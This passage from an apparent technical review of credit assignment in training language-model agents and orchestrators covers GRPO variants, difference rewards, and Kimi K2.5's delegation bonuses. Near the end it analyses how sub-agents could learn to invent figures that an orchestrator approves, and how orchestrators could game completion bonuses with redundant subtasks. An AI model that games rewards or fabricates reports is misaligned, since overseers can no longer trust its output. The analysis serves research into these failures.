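In a second set of runs, those with correct observations reached 57.9% and those with shuffled observations reached 67.9%. Wang concludes that the extra practice stabilizes training regardless of the text's content. Randomly disturbing the model's updates did not have the same effect.

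Training with the auxiliary loss sometimes collapsed. With correct observations, two of three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model fell to zero, while the third reached 85.0%. A single run with shuffled observations reached 79.3%.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) independently found that correct predictions mattered less than expected. They used a separate training stage to reward a 7-billion-parameter model for predicting observations, then tested it on ALFWorld. Its success rate rose from 11.5% to 37.3% with correct observations as targets, 34.6% with mismatched ones and 30.4% when a coin flip decided the reward. In all three cases, the model became much better at producing valid actions.

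None of these runs collapsed. Che and colleagues used situations recorded in advance, so the model could not make them more predictable by standing still. The content of predictions may still matter if developers choose it well. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), targets based on uncertainties stated in the model's output consistently worked better than predicting the next observation.

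### Phantom advantages

Both repairs that worked for Wang exist in variants of GRPO. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, while DAPO discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. But a small configuration change can make DAPO's filter useless.

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K word problems, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of up to 0.3 for length. If a group of five answers are all wrong but differ in length, their total rewards differ. A filter that removes groups with identical total rewards therefore keeps this one, and training teaches the model to give shorter wrong answers. Yu calls the resulting scores phantom advantages. A filter based only on correctness removes the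 group.

The model started at about 71.5% accuracy. After 40 training steps, the results were:

| Groups removed | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Those with identical total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Those with all answers right or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |

The GRPO figures average four runs, and the others come from one run each. In the failed runs, answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Yu repeated the comparison in a widely used training program, changing only the setting that selects which score the filter uses. Accuracy ended at 16.0% when the filter used the total reward and 76.3% when it used correctness. The program gave no warning, because both settings were valid.

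Some bonuses didn't do this damage. Accuracy stayed above 73% when Yu rewarded wrong answers for being longer or for having the right format. A model can write a long or properly formatted answer and still solve the problem, but it can't solve the problem in three tokens.

### How far the results reach

Wang tested models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters from one family, using about a quarter of the usual training and mostly one run per condition. Yu tested models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from an earlier generation of the same family. Neither study shows how often the largest models would collapse.

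The cancellation is arithmetic and doesn't depend on model size, but its effect depends on how often whole groups fail. Yu's 7-billion-parameter model solved 91% of GSM8K problems before this training, and a sample of its training batches contained at most one all-fail group in 32. On harder mathematics problems, where such groups were common, the same model collapsed to zero with the length penalty. A stronger model is therefore safer on a given task, but developers tend to add bonuses to tasks that their models still fail.

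Training can also avoid this collapse even when small differences get large advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this amplification in models that recommend products. One run with a 3-billion-parameter model became unstable, but another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists.

Removing advantage normalization can also hurt learning. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), small agents with only a sparse task reward solved a task in 11 of 20 runs when training rescaled advantages within each batch, and in none of 20 when it didn't.

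## Teams of language models: passing reward from the whole task to each agent

Developers increasingly divide long tasks among several language models. An orchestrator gives each sub-agent part of the task and combines what they send back. The task still ends in a single result, so training has to assign credit to individual agents as well as to individual actions.

### When every agent gets the team's reward

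The simplest method gives the team's reward to every agent. Suppose an orchestrator wants to know a company's revenue per employee. It asks agent A for the revenue and agent B for the number of employees. Two invented attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Agent A | Agent B | Final answer | Reward for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the annual report, which gives both figures | Returns nothing | Right | 1 |
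| 2 | Finds the annual report, which gives both figures | Returns an outdated figure, which the orchestrator uses | Wrong | 0 |

If GRPO compared these two attempts, both agents would have an advantage of +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Training would reinforce B's inaction in the first attempt and discourage A's work in the second, even though that work was just as good as before. Over many attempts, A's good work would coincide with success more often than not, but every extra agent adds noise. B may never learn to do its part if A usually covers for it.

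### Rules and agents that pay each other

In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland proposed the bucket brigade, a method that passes reward backwards along a chain of rules. His systems had many simple rules, each with a store of strength. To act, a rule bids part of its strength and gives that amount to the rule that acted before it. Only the last rule in the chain receives the outcome reward.

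Suppose three rules each start with a strength of 100 and bid 10% of it, and success earns 100. The first rule's bid leaves the system.

| Successful attempts | First rule | Second rule | Last rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |

The reward reaches one rule further back with each success, much as Q-learning moves value back one step at a time.

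In the 1990s Eric Baum turned this idea into a market called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Agents bid for control of the task. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward that follows and sells control to the next agent. An agent that buys control for 30 and improves the situation enough to sell it for 45 makes a profit of 15. An agent that does nothing useful can't expect to sell for more than it paid, and agents that run out of money disappear. Payments between agents cancel, like potential-based bonuses, so the group can gain money only from the task's rewards. Baum's machine learned to solve block-stacking puzzles.

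Both methods need many attempts before the payments stabilize. They also need agents to act one after another, because sub-agents that work in parallel have no next agent to sell to.

### The result with and without an agent

Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, also work for parallel agents. Each agent earns the team's result minus the result the team would have had without it:

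$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

In the revenue example, the annual report contains everything the orchestrator needs, so the team can succeed without B but not without A:

| Attempt | Actual result | Result without A | Result without B | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

B now gets a reward of zero when it does nothing and loses a point when it spoils the answer. An agent's actions can't change the result the team would have got without that agent, so anything the agent does to raise its own reward also raises the team's.

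A still earns 0 for its good work in the second attempt, because the team would have failed without it too. If a team fails and no single removal would have saved it, every agent earns 0, so difference rewards help little when every attempt fails. They also undervalue duplicated work. If two agents both find an essential fact, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both earn 0. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. Each of the two agents would then earn 0.5. But calculating it exactly requires a result for every subset of the team, or 1,024 results for ten agents.

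Even simple difference rewards take a lot of computation. According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, they need one extra evaluation per agent, so 100 sub-agents and eight rollouts per task would require 800 extra runs. SHARP, one of the methods in the survey, approximates Shapley values by sampling some of the possible teams, and reports an average improvement of 14.1% over its multi-agent baselines. Another, C3, uses a language model to estimate what would have happened without a contribution. This avoids rerunning the task, but the accuracy of the credit then depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

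### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Moonshot AI avoided dividing credit among sub-agents by training only the orchestrator. Its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that can create sub-agents, give them tasks and run them in parallel. The sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in training, and the orchestrator treats their reports as observations, like the results of a web search.

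Moonshot's researchers say they froze the sub-agents because training everything together is unstable and because a right or wrong answer doesn't show how well each sub-agent did. Freezing them also avoids HIRO's problem of experience going out of date as the worker changes. To save computing time, the researchers started with small sub-agents and later moved to larger ones.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

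$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first part rewards the creation of sub-agents, to counter what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself. But this bonus can encourage the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. The second part therefore rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The last part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the whole task went.

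During training, the researchers reduced both weights to zero. An invented example shows why. Suppose that the two bonuses together are worth 0.2 to an orchestrator that delegates:

| Situation | Working alone | Delegating, without bonuses | Delegating, with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Later, on a task that divides well | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Later, on a task that does not | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

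Early in training, the orchestrator divides tasks badly, so without the bonuses it would learn to stop delegating before it could improve. Later, it no longer needs the bonuses for tasks that divide well, and on other tasks they make the orchestrator delegate when it should work alone.

Moonshot also limited attempts by the length of the longest chain of work instead of the total amount. In each stage $t$, the orchestrator takes some steps and may start a group of sub-agents. The report counts

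$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big( S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i} \Big)$$

where $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the orchestrator's steps and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the steps of sub-agent $i$. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31. Dividing the same 52 steps into 17, 17 and 18 reduces it to 19. Adding a useless sub-agent that takes 15 steps would leave the count at 19, so this measure gives the orchestrator no reason to create one, but no reason to avoid it either.

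The training tasks included searches across many sources and other work that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel. As training progressed, both its accuracy and its use of parallel sub-agents rose. These are the final scores:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
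| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

Part of the team's improvement on BrowseComp comes from how it uses memory. A single agent fills its limited working memory with search results, while an orchestrator receives only its sub-agents' reports. When the single agent could compress or discard old material, it scored 74.9%, and the team's lead fell from 17.8 points to 3.5. Moonshot's own test also uses tasks designed to favor parallel work.

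None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the two bonuses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls Moonshot's method the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but notes that the company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce it. The missing details include how quickly the bonuses fell to zero.

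### Grading turns instead of tokens

Training can also assign credit at several levels within a single language model. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) treats turns and tokens as separate levels. If an agent takes ten turns of 100 tokens each, a method that treats every token as an action has to pass the final reward back through 1,000 steps. One such method took more than ten days to converge on one of the paper's tasks.

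ArCHer trains a critic that estimates the value of a whole turn, so the reward has to propagate back over only ten steps. The critic's estimates then determine the reward for writing each turn. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 0.3 before the agent acts and 0.5 after it writes a particular search query. The query's reward is the difference, 0.2, and training makes all its tokens more likely.

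The critic can learn repeatedly from old attempts, and the part that writes tokens can train on the critic's scores without using the website or tool. Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as methods that learn only from fresh attempts. They tested it on models with up to 7 billion parameters. ArCHer's upper level grades turns but sets no subgoals, so nothing in the method keeps the agent to a plan from one turn to the next.

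### Separate credit for the plan and its execution

In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model acts as both manager and worker. At every turn it decides whether to keep its current subgoal, writes a new one if necessary, and then chooses an action. The only reward comes from the task, but the training method estimates separate credit for each of the three decisions.

Suppose a household agent has to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet. When it is about to choose a subgoal, a critic estimates its chance of success at 40%. It chooses to find the cup, and by the time it is ready for another subgoal the estimate is 60%. In the simplest version of the calculation, which looks only one subgoal ahead and ignores discounting, the choice of subgoal earns +0.20. Each action on the way earns the change in a second estimate, which takes the current subgoal into account:

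| Action | Estimate before | Estimate after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the table | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Go to the sink | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

The decision to switch subgoals or keep the current one gets credit based on how much better the new subgoal looks than the old one. If switching would raise the estimated value from 0.50 to 0.60, and the model had a 30% chance of switching, then switching gets a credit of $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ and keeping the old subgoal gets $-0.3 \times 0.1 = -0.03$.

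With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld's household tasks and 83.3% of WebShop's shopping tasks, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for GiGPO. Part of the improvement comes simply from making the model write down a subgoal. Peng and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld by giving other training methods the same format:

| Training method | Usual format | Format with subgoals |
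|---|---|---|
| PPO (uses one value estimate per step) | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

HiPER extends PPO, so the first and last rows are the most useful comparison. Of the 27-point difference between them, about 13 points come from the format and about 14 from the separate credit. The figures are averages over three runs.

HiPER's model also avoided the collapse common in earlier hierarchies that learned only from the outcome. It switched subgoals often at first, then learned to keep one for several turns. One likely reason is that a language model has already learned from its training text what sensible subgoals look like, whereas a network trained from scratch has to learn this too.

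### Rewarding the choice of agent

Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, trained an orchestrator that only chooses which agent should act next. Their system, Puppeteer, has a fixed pool of agents that combine different models, tools and ways of reasoning, such as criticizing a draft or breaking down a problem. The reward is the quality of the final answer minus a charge for computation at each step:

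$$\lambda F \log\!\left(1 + \frac{t}{\varphi}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the step, $\varphi$ is the maximum number of steps, $F$ reflects how much computation the step uses, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If $F$ is 1 and $\varphi$ is 4, a right answer receives about 0.94 after two steps and about 0.81 after four, ignoring discounting. Unlike Moonshot's critical steps, this penalty reduces the reward with every unnecessary call to an agent.

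Puppeteer uses REINFORCE and does not identify which choices affected the reward. This is less of a problem here because an attempt contains only about four choices, compared with thousands of tokens for a model that learns to write the answers itself.

Training helped some teams much more than others. In a team built entirely on one 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on four benchmarks from 0.51 to 0.61. In a team that mixed small models, it raised the average only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores fell on two of the four benchmarks. The orchestrator started from a 70-billion-parameter model, so comparisons with the small models alone partly reflect the larger model's contribution.

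### Which levels get their own reward

Zhang's survey of agent teams covers 84 papers, benchmarks and systems up to May 2026 and labels each by the level at which it assigns a reward or credit:

| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Individual agent | 23 |
| Role, such as planner or critic | 10 |
| Orchestrator | 8 |
| Turn | 5 |
| Message between agents | 2 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Zhang chose the entries by hand, so the counts do not measure how common each approach is. But they fit with the survey of credit assignment, in which only four of 56 core methods were designed for teams.

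Dr. MAS, which both surveys cover, gives each agent its own score with a simple change to how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose a coding agent has rewards of 0.8 and 1.0 in two attempts, while a search agent that works on harder tasks has rewards of 0 and 0.2. Pooling all four rewards gives the coder two positive advantages and the searcher two negative ones, so training discourages even the searcher's better attempt. Dr. MAS instead compares each agent only with itself, so the better attempt gets +1 and the worse one −1 for both agents. Zhang reports that this kept training stable where ordinary GRPO failed to settle.

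Orchestrators are harder to score because their decisions change which agents exist. If an orchestrator creates a sub-agent and the task succeeds, that success doesn't show whether the task would have succeeded without the sub-agent. Zhang found no method that estimates this directly, and none that explicitly trains the decision to stop. Puppeteer comes close to the second, since its orchestrator can choose an agent that ends the attempt and is penalized for every step until it does.

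Most of the academic methods also trained on attempts of at most about 100 decisions, while Moonshot reports systems that take thousands of steps. Zhang warns that the published results may therefore make credit assignment look easier than it is in practice.

### Where rewards inside a team go wrong

A sub-agent can complete its subtask without helping the team. If an orchestrator gives ten sub-agents the same search, all ten may finish, and Moonshot's bonus for completed subtasks would then be at its maximum. The bonus is lower when subtasks are impossible or never finished, but not when they are trivial or redundant. Only the outcome reward discourages trivial or redundant subtasks, and only if they make the final result worse or use up a limited budget.

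For this reason, some methods tie local rewards to the outcome. According to Zhang, Context-Folding gives each subtask roughly the reward for the whole task, plus or minus 0.2 depending on whether the agent kept to its assignment. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the reward for a subtask would be 0.8 or 1.2 in a successful attempt and −0.2 or 0.2 in a failed one. Keeping to a useless assignment in a failed attempt therefore always earns less than taking part in a successful one. However, as with team spirit in Dota 2, giving each agent a larger share of the team's reward brings back more of the noise.

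Orchestrators can also delegate more than is useful. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested language models as orchestrators and measured how many sub-agents they ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* explains that an orchestrator also has to avoid repeated work and unnecessary waiting. These results don't show that Moonshot's bonus caused the extra delegation, since the bonus had fallen to zero by the end of training and the models differ in many other ways.

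Reward is hardest to assign when the orchestrator is wrong. Suppose it asks a sub-agent for a company's profit when the task requires revenue, and the sub-agent finds the correct profit. Under reward hiding, the feudal rule that rewards an agent for following even mistaken orders, the sub-agent would earn its reward. Sharing the team's reward would instead penalize it for the orchestrator's mistake.

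But reward hiding assumes that the orchestrator can tell whether a sub-agent did what it asked. Dayan and Hinton's managers could check which part of the maze the learner had reached, whereas an orchestrator often has only a written report. If, for example, the orchestrator accepts 80% of invented figures but only 10% of honest replies that no figure is available, training on its approval teaches sub-agents to invent figures. The problem can be harder to notice when the judge and the trained model come from the same family. Zhang warns that both may then drift together until the reward carries no information.

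There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model teams, warns only that a central orchestrator may become a single point of failure as a team grows. Moonshot's sub-agents are frozen, so they can't learn to satisfy a mistaken orchestrator, and a bad instruction lowers only the orchestrator's reward. But they also can't get better at their own part of the work.
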